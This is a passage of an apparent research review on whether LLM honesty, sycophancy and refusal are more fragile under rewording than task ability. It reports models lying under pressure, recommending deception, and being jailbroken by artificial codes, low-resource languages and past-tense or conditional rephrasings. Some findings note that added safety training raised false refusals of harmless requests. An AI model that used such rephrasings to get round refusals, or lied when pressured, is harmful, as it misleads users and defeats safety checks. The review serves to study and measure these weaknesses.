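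TruthfulQA compares what a model says with the truth, but doesn't measure what the model believes. Early on, larger models scored worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but even larger models later scored better. A model that repeats a misconception may have learned it as fact, or may be imitating what people often say despite having learned the right answer. So when rewording changes whether GPT-4.1 answers a TruthfulQA question correctly, we can't tell whether its honesty has changed.

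MASK measures a model's beliefs separately from its statements. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement, and neutral questions that show what the model otherwise answers. Ren and colleagues report full results for a set of early-2025 models, none of which was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, more training compute was associated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60), so honesty is clearly not just another measure of capability.

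MASK has only one wording of each pressure prompt, so it doesn't show whether rewording changes how often models lie. Anyone who reworded the prompts would also have to allow for errors in the labels. The automatic labels agreed with human ones on 86% of 150 sampled examples, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and the judgments of a model that assessed the whole conversation.

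### Dilemmas in which honesty is costly

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recommend honesty in dilemmas. Each dilemma has an honest option, a deceptive option and a stated downside to honesty. In one scenario from their DoubleBind dataset, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. They also added downsides to the dilemmas in DailyDilemmas, an existing collection. They tested six open models with 4–30 billion parameters, along with Gemini 3 Flash.

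When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Higher costs made honesty less likely, while reasoning before answering made it more likely. Yuan and colleagues then disturbed the models in three ways:

- Paraphrase: they changed the wording and punctuation of each dilemma, and sometimes the order of the options.
- Resampling: they had the model reason about the identical prompt five times at temperature 1.
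- Internal noise: they added small random values to the model's internal activity as it produced its answer.

Few honest answers became deceptive after paraphrasing or resampling, but a substantial share of deceptive answers became honest. Yuan and colleagues plot these rates but don't state the numbers. Internal noise also flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones when the models reasoned first. When they answered immediately, it had a significant effect on only one model, on one of the two datasets. The researchers suggest that noise builds up over long reasoning.

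The researchers conclude that deception is "metastable": deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of a model's internal space, and a small disturbance can push the model out of them. To test this, they took the internal states at the end of two pieces of reasoning that led to the same choice, and moved gradually from one state to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the choice stayed the same along the whole path for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. The gap was wider in Olmo 3 7B, where it stayed the same for all 294 honest pairs but only 146 of 294 deceptive pairs. But in the smallest Gemma and Qwen models, the choice never changed for either kind of pair unless the researchers added noise, so the explanation fits some models better than others.

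### The effect of an honest majority

Suppose a model chooses honesty in 80 of 100 dilemmas and deception in the other 20, and rewording leaves those totals unchanged. Equal numbers of answers must then flip in each direction. If eight flip each way, the flip rate is 10% for honest answers and 40% for deceptive ones. While the totals stay the same, the deceptive flip rate will be four times the honest one, whatever causes the flips. If the model chose honesty in 90 dilemmas, the deceptive rate would be nine times the honest one.

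Accuracy shows a similar pattern. When Faghih and colleagues took the majority vote across paraphrases, about 2% of GPT-4.1's correct GSM8K answers became failures, while 22% of its failures became correct answers. On TruthfulQA, the figures were about 6% and 14%. The margin model would explain this if GPT-4.1's failures were mostly on questions near the limit of its ability.

Yuan and colleagues would need to find a ratio larger than expected when most answers are honest, or evidence that paraphrasing raises honesty overall, to show that deception is especially unstable. When they resampled answers to the same prompt, deceptive answers still flipped more often than honest ones, so it is hard to attribute the difference to wording.

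One of their analyses partly answers this objection. They took equal numbers of cases in which reasoning moved the model towards honesty and towards deception, and checked which option it favoured after each sentence. Unbroken runs of honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones. However, among answers that the model later abandoned, the honest and deceptive runs did not differ significantly in length.

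Some paraphrases swapped the order of the options, and the models tended to favour whichever came last, so some flips had nothing to do with wording. The experiment also covers only part of honesty, because the model just chooses between two options in a story. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that recommending deception differs from what a model would do under stress. A model could advise a user to correct the manager and still mislead that user in another situation.

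Whatever makes deceptive answers less stable, honest answers rarely flip when a prompt is reworded, which counts against the idea that safety behaviours are generally brittle.

### Instructions to be honest or to lie

Honesty looks less stable when the prompt asks for a falsehood. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studied quantized models, meaning models compressed by storing their parameters less precisely. The models received an instruction to be honest, to judge correctness neutrally or to lie, and then judged simple statements, such as that a city is in a given country. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, for 18 instructions in all.

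Accuracy was fairly stable across the honest and neutral versions but varied widely across the deceptive ones. Uncompressed models showed the same pattern, so compression was not the main cause. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly after a deceptive instruction. The wording therefore seems to have affected whether the models obeyed the instruction to lie, rather than whether they could recognise the truth.

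This is weak evidence that honesty is sensitive to surface changes. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for versions that would steer models effectively, and the results were not always close paraphrases. Some told the model to lie, while others told it to mislead users or to make sure its answer was wrong. A model that always lied on request would also have looked stable. The swings suggest that the demands to tell the truth and to follow instructions were closely balanced, so a small change could determine which one the model met.

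Measures of honesty based on a model's internal activity can also depend on wording. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones. A classifier could tell the copies' internal activity apart almost perfectly on the original questions but did little better than chance on paraphrases. It still worked almost perfectly on unrelated MMLU questions for four of the five models, so something besides the wording may have differed in the paraphrase test. The test measured how well the classifier worked, not how the models answered.

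### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. It can depend strongly on how the user phrases a message. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found substantially more sycophancy when the user's input was not a question. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

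These rewordings also give the model new information. "Bleach is safe on a wool carpet" has almost the same words as "Is bleach safe on a wool carpet?", but it tells the model what the user believes. Asking "are you sure?" suggests that the first answer was wrong. A model might reasonably take either into account, although it shouldn't give up a correct answer just to agree. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies report a single flip rate, which also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

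A better test keeps the kind of pressure the same and changes only its wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) did this with models that process both images and text, using three extra paraphrases for each kind of pressure. Measured in log-odds, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. A plain statement of the user's view was the most effective pressure in every wording, but rewording had enough effect to make the ranking of the weaker kinds unclear.

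*SyPS* (2026) includes a smaller check on prompts that ask the model to judge independently, even if that means disagreeing with the user. On one dataset, the original wording lowered the sycophancy measure by 0.196, and two paraphrases lowered it by an average of 0.182. On another, the reductions were 0.042 and 0.029. The effect kept its direction on both datasets, but averaging the two paraphrases can hide differences between them.

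If safety training made models especially sensitive to phrasing, we might expect base models to be less sensitive. But *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites evidence that, on survey questions phrased as statements to agree with, models trained on human feedback were less sensitive than base models. Survey answers are only a rough guide to sycophancy, though, because a survey question may not reveal what the user thinks.

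### Choices between protection and property

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, checked their paraphrases more thoroughly than most. They asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger, or to an object about to be damaged. In one scenario, a healthy Labrador stands in five centimetres of water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. They treat neither choice as morally correct.

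A language model reworded all 285 prompts, and two others checked whether each rewording kept the meaning and the details of the task. This left 262 paraphrases. The researchers inspected 50 of them and found no changes of meaning. The table shows how often four models chose the person or animal. Unlike the others, Jev returns a structured decision instead of text.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
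|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes was statistically reliable, but Jev's interval is wide enough to include a fall of more than 20 points. Flips in opposite directions could also cancel out in the averages. Any measure of these flips would need to account for variation between runs, because the three models that answer in text gave conflicting choices on 35–38% of prompts when the original wording was run four times.

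Another experiment by Li and colleagues tested more directly whether models respond to meaning. They edited the models' written reasoning to remove claims that living beings come before property, which made three Qwen models choose the person or animal 10–15 points less often. Paraphrasing the claims did not have the same effect.

But these choices may be weak evidence about safety training. Qwen base models of two sizes chose the person or animal in 28% and 33% of responses, compared with 32% and 37% after post-training. Neither increase was reliable. The preference seems to come largely from pretraining, so its stability doesn't show that behaviours learned in post-training are equally stable.

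### Comparison with refusal and accuracy

Rewording can change refusals mostly in one direction, as it can with honesty and accuracy. In the experiment with 370 harmful requests, rephrasing them as indirect questions made at least 45 of DeepSeek-V3's 70 unsafe replies safe. All four rewordings together led to unsafe replies on only 23 of the 300 requests the model had originally handled safely. By contrast, GPT-4o mini clearly became less safe in Chinese, and the paraphrase tests of honesty, sycophancy and value-laden choices found nothing comparable.

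When nothing in the prompt favours a falsehood, honesty responds to rewording like accuracy does, because the honest answer is the model's best answer. Honesty is more like refusal if the prompt gives the model a reason to deceive or agree. The outcome then depends on how strongly the model's training favours honesty over the competing demand, and rewording can change it when the two are closely balanced.

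None of this suggests that honesty is more sensitive to rewording than accuracy, though there is the least evidence about honesty under pressure. A more direct test would be to paraphrase MASK's pressure prompts and its neutral questions in the same way, to show whether a model's statements change more than its beliefs do.

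## Experiments that measure safety and task performance under the same change

Models that have learned to read an artificial code can solve many tasks in it about as well as in plain English, but they refuse far fewer harmful requests. This is the clearest sign so far that safety behaviours are more sensitive to rephrasing than capabilities are, though the way the models learned the code may explain much of the gap. Results from natural languages are more mixed, and some kinds of heavy rewriting reduce accuracy as well as refusal.

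### Tasks and harmful requests in code

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) re-encodes questions and requests with a fixed, reversible rule, so a model that can read the code receives the same question or request. At first the models could not read it. GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful content in reply to encoded requests from AdvBench, which alone would have made it look perfectly safe, but it also got every encoded question from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K wrong.

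The researchers then taught the models the code. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and four open models of 7–8 billion parameters on encoded examples, and instead gave Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet about 10,000 tokens of examples in the prompt. Each test had 100 items, which the models answered both in plain English and in the code. The researchers decoded the replies before scoring them, and counted a reply as unsafe compliance only if two model judges each rated its harm at least 3 out of 5.

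The table shows the fine-tuned models' results in percent. In each cell, the first figure is for plain English and the second is for the code.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 / 53.0 | 89.0 / 90.0 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 13.3 / 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 / 37.0 | 57.3 / 72.3 | 63.3 / 64.3 | 3.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7 / 28.0 | 78.7 / 65.0 | 54.7 / 55.3 | 18.7 / 69.7 |
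| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 / 40.0 | 75.0 / 68.3 | 75.0 / 4.7 | 3.7 / 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3 / 29.0 | 75.0 / 68.7 | 52.7 / 54.0 | 80.3 / 78.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy changed by 1 to 10 points, while its unsafe compliance rose by 61 points. The different starting levels do not explain this gap, because on a normal curve the rise in unsafe compliance is a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the fall on MMLU.

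Two of the open models had unusual results. Mistral already complied with 80.3% of the harmful requests in plain English, so its compliance rate had little room to rise. Qwen lost almost all its ability to solve GSM8K problems in code, a 70-point fall that was larger than its 63-point rise in unsafe compliance.

Results also varied among the models that learned from examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points on any test, but its unsafe compliance rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's unsafe compliance rose only from 0% to 12%. Its accuracy stayed high on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K but fell more on MMLU, which Li and colleagues attribute to a reserved style of answering multiple-choice questions. They also tested GPT-5.3 Instant, which complied with 1% of the encoded harmful requests and usually switched back to plain English to refuse.

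Each test has only 100 items, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of almost 10 points either way. Sampling error could therefore explain the smaller changes in accuracy, but not the 61-point rise in unsafe compliance.

The table also leaves out what the models lost in learning the code. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.3% on MMLU in plain English and never complied with a harmful request. Compared with that baseline, the fine-tuned model's MMLU score in code was 26 points lower and its unsafe compliance was 74 points higher. The gap remains large, but the claim that capability barely suffered holds only when plain English and code are compared after fine-tuning.

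The gap also appeared with three other codes. Li and colleagues tested two on Llama 3, where unsafe compliance rose by 69 and 56 points, and the third on Gemini 3 Flash, where it rose by 22 points. No accuracy score fell by more than 13 points.

They also added random errors to the encoded text, which made it harder to read. With a 5% rate of random deletions, Llama 3 solved 62.0% of the GSM8K problems and complied with 64.3% of the harmful requests. With a 40% rate, it solved 1.3% of the problems and complied with 0.7% of the requests. Mismatched generalization predicts this result for prompts that a model can no longer understand.

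Random insertions had a different effect. At the 40% rate, Llama's accuracy was below 1% on all three tests, but its unsafe compliance was still 36.0%. A model may need only the gist of a request to write something harmful, but it needs the details to solve a mathematics problem. Scoring was also stricter for tasks, where a correct answer counted only if the model had first restated the question correctly.

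### What the models learned along with the code

An obvious problem with the runs described so far is that a tenth of the examples that taught the code were harmful requests with harmful answers. The models had therefore directly practised complying with harmful requests in code, though not with the requests in the test.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 with only harmless examples. Unsafe compliance was 1.7% in plain English and 40.3% in code, while accuracy differed by no more than 3 points on any of the three tasks. The gap in unsafe compliance widened when harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, reaching 5.3% in plain English and 79.7% in code.

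The gap is almost 39 points even though the training set contained no harmful examples, but harmless examples can also teach a model to comply. Every encoded request in that set received a cooperative answer, so the model may have learned to comply with any request in this code, as well as how to read it.

The comparison also favoured capability because the models had been trained on encoded questions of the same kinds as those in the three task tests, including problems from GSM8K itself, but had never been trained to refuse encoded requests. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to leave one kind of task out of the encoded training data and test whether the models could still do it when it was encoded.

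Two further runs on Llama 3 did the reverse and gave the model practice in refusing. Refusals made up a tenth of the training data, either in plain English or in code.

| Training data for Llama 3 | Unsafe compliance, plain English | Unsafe compliance, code | GSM8K accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples only | 1.7% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| With refusals in plain English | 1.7% | 38.3% | 64.0% |
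| With refusals in code | 1.0% | 8.3% | 65.3% |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal learned in one form does not carry over to another. They also argue that fine-tuning had not simply eroded the model's safety, because the model still rarely complied with unsafe requests in plain English. The second argument is sound, but the first is weaker because the training data contained refusals only in plain English, and every encoded request in it had a cooperative answer. A model that had learned to comply with any encoded request would have produced the same results.

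Either way, giving the model a modest number of examples removed most of the gap. It could evidently refuse in code after that, with no loss of accuracy.

The format of the replies also affected the results. When the fine-tuned models answered a task question in code, they first wrote the question out in plain English, but they did not have to do this for harmful requests. Li and colleagues reran the harmless-only experiment on Llama 3 and Gemma, using the same format for task questions and harmful requests. Without the plain-English step, unsafe compliance in code was 41.3% for Llama and 48.7% for Gemma, similar to the earlier results. With the step required for every prompt, it fell to 14.3% and 20.7%. Gemma's rate in plain English was 17.7%, so its gap between code and plain English had almost disappeared.

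The researchers treat the plain-English step as a flaw in a test of whether refusal carries over to the code, because it brings back the refusal the model learned in plain English. But the step also shows that the models could understand encoded harmful requests, and often refused them after writing them out in plain English.

Multiple-choice questions differ from AdvBench's requests in many ways besides being harmless, so Li and colleagues turned 100 AdvBench requests into harmless ones with a similar subject, structure and length. Four of the models in the main experiment fulfilled 85–99% of these in plain English and only 0.7–4.4 percentage points fewer in code. Putting the original requests in code raised the same models' unsafe compliance by 51–64 points. This largely rules out the difference between exam questions and open-ended instructions as the cause of the gap.

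It doesn't show whether the models had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The models already fulfilled most of the harmless requests in plain English, so a general increase in willingness to answer would barely have raised that rate.

The effect extended beyond refusal. Li and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of answers that sided with the user's stated view against the reference answer. This share rose from 52.0% in plain English to 68.7% in code for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 56.0% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. They also asked questions about people from two social groups, where the text gave no basis for choosing between them. The share of answers that followed a stereotype rose from 2.0% to 15.7% for Gemini and from 7.3% to 28.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

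The bias result partly reflects capability, because the right answer to those questions is that the text does not give enough information, and a model that reads less well is more likely to miss this. A fairer measure would subtract the number of answers that went against the stereotype from the number that matched it, since misreading should increase both. The sycophancy result is harder to explain by misreading, because the models already sided with the user about half the time and misreading would not obviously favour the user.

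Li and colleagues say that their conclusions apply mainly to this controlled setting, not to the full range of realistic user behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to work in a new form without learning to refuse harmful requests in that form, but it provides little evidence about ordinary rewording.

### Understanding a request and still answering it

Some tests use ordinary English and check separately whether the model has understood the request. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called RiskCueBench, which expresses 160 intents, 120 of them high-risk, in 640 prompts. The researchers gave every prompt to 25 groups of models twice, once asking the model to state the action, object, goal, context and format of the request, and once letting it simply respond.

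Each high-risk intent appears in four versions, which vary in whether the prompt is general or specific and whether it names the risk openly. The specific versions add context, such as a setting or a constraint, but no working details of how to do anything harmful. For example, a general prompt might concern unauthorised access to a private digital resource, and a specific one would place the same aim in a scenario.

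Wang and colleagues scored each statement of intent from 0 to 4 and counted 3 or more as a success, which meant the model had to identify the action, object and goal. Models succeeded on both prompts in 2,335 of 3,000 pairs of general and specific prompts. In those pairs, the specific wording lowered the refusal rate by 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.068 to 0.308). Unsafe cooperation rose by 0.107, but this was not quite significant in the main analysis after correction for multiple tests. Naming the risk explicitly had no clear effect.

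Refusal fell by nearly the same amount, 0.164, when the researchers included every pair regardless of understanding. So failure to understand the request can't explain most of the drop, at least by this fairly lenient standard.

The result is less certain under a stricter standard. In the 766 pairs where the model got the full 4 points on both versions, refusal fell by only 0.064, with an interval from 0 to 0.188. Partial misunderstanding may have contributed to the main result. However, the stricter test also selects different models and prompts, and models that state intents more completely may also have better safety training. Sensitivity varied between models, as Gemma models became much less safe with specific wording while DeepSeek and GLM models changed little.

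The labels are another source of doubt. Three language models labelled the replies, and a further AI-assisted review settled the most important disagreements. Wang and colleagues compared the final labels with human judgements on 400 records. The labels and the human judgements agreed on 77% of refusals and 77% of cases of unsafe cooperation, but on only 40% of overall safety scores, which ran from 0 to 4. The records were chosen to include many borderline cases, so agreement on typical replies would probably be higher. The direction of the main effect doesn't depend on these labels, because two simple text-matching rules for detecting refusals also showed falls, of 0.074 and 0.205. But the size of the effect depends a lot on what counts as a refusal.

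A more basic objection is that making a request specific changes more than its wording. The general and specific versions share an action, an object and a goal, but their context and format differ, and context can affect whether a request deserves an answer. A question about getting into a locked account may call for caution on its own, but for practical advice when the user describes an ordinary workplace problem. In a separate experiment on six models, Wang and colleagues found that added constraints lowered the overall safety score the most, by 0.71 points. A constraint changes what the user wants, so some change in the reply is reasonable.

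In RiskCueBench, only one of 2,000 replies to harmless prompts was a false refusal, which is evidence that the models did not refuse indiscriminately. But such a low rate means that the harmless prompts were too easy to show whether specific wording shifts the threshold for refusing. RiskCueBench also doesn't measure task accuracy, so it can't show that safety changes more than capability does. It shows the weaker result that models can understand a request and still respond to it differently.

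### Refusal and accuracy across languages

Translation is closer to everyday use than an artificial code, and models learn other languages in pretraining rather than from a researcher's examples. Refusal rates fall most in languages with little text online. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models of 7–9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle seven, and 43.9% in the six least represented, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

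In that last group the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently. The models behind these averages differed widely. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5 and from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma 2.

These figures don't show that the models kept their capabilities, because Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, and a confused or useless reply is not a refusal. They found internal evidence that the models still detected harmfulness in these languages, but a model could do that without being able to give a useful answer.

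*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3–14 billion parameters. They could state the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0–48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The rate of harmful replies also fell, from 64.3% to 52.7%, because the models more often failed to produce a usable answer, not because they refused more often. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% of the replies without harmful content were real refusals, while 79.2% either objected to the language or failed to do the task.

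Counting harmful replies would therefore make these models look safer in the lower-resource languages, but counting refusals would not. *AfriGuard* (2026) found a related pattern in African languages, where replies were more often both unsafe and badly written than in English. It warns that scoring refusal without checking language quality can make a model look safer than it is.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. They measured refusal and accuracy in the same two models, using the same items in English and in translation into 11 other languages. The table gives results for seven of the languages. Refusal is the share of 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that the model refused, and accuracy is the share of 100 MATH-500 problems that it solved.

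| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, refusal | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, refusal | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% | 74.0% |
| Arabic | 85.0% | 24.0% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Chinese | 87.0% | 36.4% | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| Hindi | 84.0% | 31.0% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
| Persian | 82.0% | 32.0% | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Russian | 87.0% | 38.4% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| Turkish | 74.0% | 28.3% | 83.0% | 58.6% |

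Mathematics accuracy fell by more percentage points than refusal in eight of the twelve comparisons with English, and by the same amount in one. But in English, the models were much closer to 100% on refusal than on mathematics. If we convert the rates to positions on a normal curve, Llama's refusal shifted more than its accuracy in five of the six languages, while Qwen's did so in only two. Llama's refusal was therefore more sensitive than its accuracy on the normal-curve scale but not in percentage points, and Qwen's wasn't clearly more sensitive on either scale.

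A length limit cut off more replies in other languages than in English, which may have lowered accuracy in those languages. It would have affected refusals less, because they usually come in the first sentences. A model judge rated nearly all the translations as faithful, but Al Sahili and colleagues had not yet had people check them. Many of the individual differences are too small to be reliable with 100 items.

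The two models failed in opposite ways. On XSTest, Llama refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen refused unsafe prompts at a fairly stable rate, but its false refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. If translation simply weakened safety training, Qwen should not have become more cautious.

When the harmful requests came inside long, elaborate prompts, the models even refused more often in some languages than in English. In Bengali, the refusal rate was 28 points higher for Llama and 41 points higher for Qwen. When the models did answer, their answers also contained less harmful content outside English. Al Sahili and colleagues think the models followed these prompts less competently, rather than becoming safer.

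Tests of commercial models also found no uniform loss of safety. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) collected 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of models from five families, in ten languages. In 22 of the configurations, harmful requests succeeded more often in English than in low-resource languages. Some of these models may have better multilingual safety training, and some may be less able to help in those languages, but the success rate of harmful requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

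### When getting past refusal damages the answer

Jailbreaks are the usual evidence that refusal is fragile, but some also make the model much less capable. This loss is hard to measure with harmful requests, because judging whether a dangerous answer is correct takes expertise and few researchers have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by instructing or fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions with known answers. They then applied eight existing jailbreaks and checked whether the models' answers were correct.

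They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so continued refusals don't add to the tax. The largest loss was 92%, on mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems, and a loss of that size would leave it solving fewer than 8%.

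Other methods caused almost no loss of accuracy, which shows that training the models to refuse had not removed their ability to solve the problems. Methods that had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt caused the largest losses. Some of the rewriting may have dropped or obscured facts needed to solve the problem, although the researchers told the rewriting model not to change the core question. How often a method got past refusal poorly predicted how much it reduced accuracy.

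Refusing mathematics is an artificial behaviour, so Nikolić and colleagues also used the existing safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded GSM8K problems to mention harmful subjects but kept the arithmetic the same. They tried up to five subjects for each problem until the model refused, and it refused 92.8% of the resulting problems. For comparison, they wrote strange but harmless versions about things such as unicorns. When jailbreaks got the model to answer the harmful-sounding problems, its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the unicorn versions.

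These refusals show sensitivity to surface features, since the answer to a sum is no more dangerous when the sum is about bombs. But the researchers kept changing the subject matter until the model refused, so 92.8% is not an estimate of how often it would refuse such problems in general.

Newer models lose less task performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. Losses were larger on tasks that required more reasoning.

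If a heavily rewritten prompt gets past refusal but also ruins the answer, it is not evidence that refusal is more sensitive to rephrasing than capability is. As models get better at understanding unusual prompts, however, the same change may weaken refusal without reducing accuracy, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument about scale.

### The joint measurements side by side

The table lists the main experiments that measured both safety and task performance, including Lyu and colleagues' test of chat templates. Changes are in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

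No row in the table covers plain English paraphrase. Capability clearly held up better than safety only under an artificial code and under a change of template after fine-tuning, and in both cases the researchers had trained the model on one form of prompt just before the test. When models relied on languages they already knew, accuracy or understanding often fell along with safety.

| Experiment | Change to the prompt | Models | Task performance | Safety behaviour |
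|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Artificial code, with some harmful training examples | GPT-4.1 mini | −9.7, +1.0 and +5.0 on three tests | Unsafe compliance +61.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Artificial code, with harmless training examples only | Llama 3 8B | −0.6, +3.0 and −2.7 on three tests | Unsafe compliance +38.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Artificial code, with examples in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | Changes of 7.3 or less | Unsafe compliance +40.7 |
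| Lyu and colleagues | Plain template instead of the task template used in fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B Chat | Accuracy −17.5 | Unsafe compliance −38.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | More specific wording | 25 model groups | No accuracy test; intent recovered in both versions | Refusal −17.5 |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | English to Turkish | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy −15.7 | Refusal −20.0 |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | English to Turkish | Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy −15.4 | Refusal −8.0 |
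| Aziz and colleagues | High-resource to low-resource languages | Three open models | No accuracy test; 9.8% of harmless requests refused | Refusal −44.0 |
| *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* | English to four lower-resource languages | Four models, 3–14B | Goals recovered: 99.2% to between 10.0% and 48.4% | Harmful replies −11.6, without more refusal |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Eight jailbreak methods | Llama 3.1 models | Between almost none and 92% of original accuracy lost | Refusal bypassed at widely varying rates |

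## Sentence structure as a cue for refusal and for answers

Changing the grammar of a harmful request can make a model much more likely to answer it. Sentence structure can also affect whether a model answers a factual question correctly. The evidence about refusal is more detailed, but each of the main experiments measured only one of the two behaviours.

### The past tense

Interest in grammar began with *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), which used a language model to turn the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench into questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful content for 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one past-tense attempt, and 88% in at least one of 20 attempts. Questions about the future were less effective than questions about the past, with rates of 61% rather than 88% for GPT-4o and 5% rather than 53% for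 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A change of tense affects a question's meaning as well as its wording. "How did people get red wine out of wool carpets?" is partly a question about history, and there may be good reason for a model to refuse historical questions less often. That may explain why a model answers a harmful request rephrased in the past tense, but it does not excuse a reply with the same harmful content.

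Further training largely removed the weakness but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests mixed with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, unsafe compliance over 20 attempts fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 6%. When they made up 5%, unsafe compliance fell to zero, but refusals of harmless requests reached 22%.

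### Eight grammatical forms

The past-tense experiment changed the requests' tense and also turned commands into questions, so it could not show which change mattered. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes in *Mood Matters*. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each JailbreakBench request in seven other grammatical forms and checked samples by hand. The table shows the carpet question in all eight forms.

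| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Command (imperative) | "Explain how to get red wine out of a wool carpet." |
| Statement | "I would like to know how to get red wine out of a wool carpet." |
| Conditional | "If someone wanted to get red wine out of a wool carpet, how would they do it?" |
| Noun phrase | "Methods for the removal of red wine from a wool carpet" |
| Present question | "How do people get red wine out of a wool carpet?" |
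| Past question | "How did people get red wine out of a wool carpet?" |
| Future question | "How will people get red wine out of a wool carpet?" |
| Passive question | "How is red wine removed from a wool carpet?" |

They gave every version to each of 16 open models ten times and counted a request as a failure if at least one of the ten replies was harmful. The failure rate was between 15 points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B) higher for the worst form than for commands. This gap widened with size in three of the eight model families, so larger models were not reliably safer.

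The conditional was the worst form for all 16 models, so chance is unlikely to explain why it looks bad in the worst-case figures. Klerings and colleagues also allowed ten tries for the commands, so the comparison is equal in that respect. But ten tries magnify differences. If a model fails 2% of the time on one form and 10% on another, and the tries are independent, the failure rates over ten tries are 18% and 65%. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap was 60 points over ten tries and 24 points with a single reply and no randomness.

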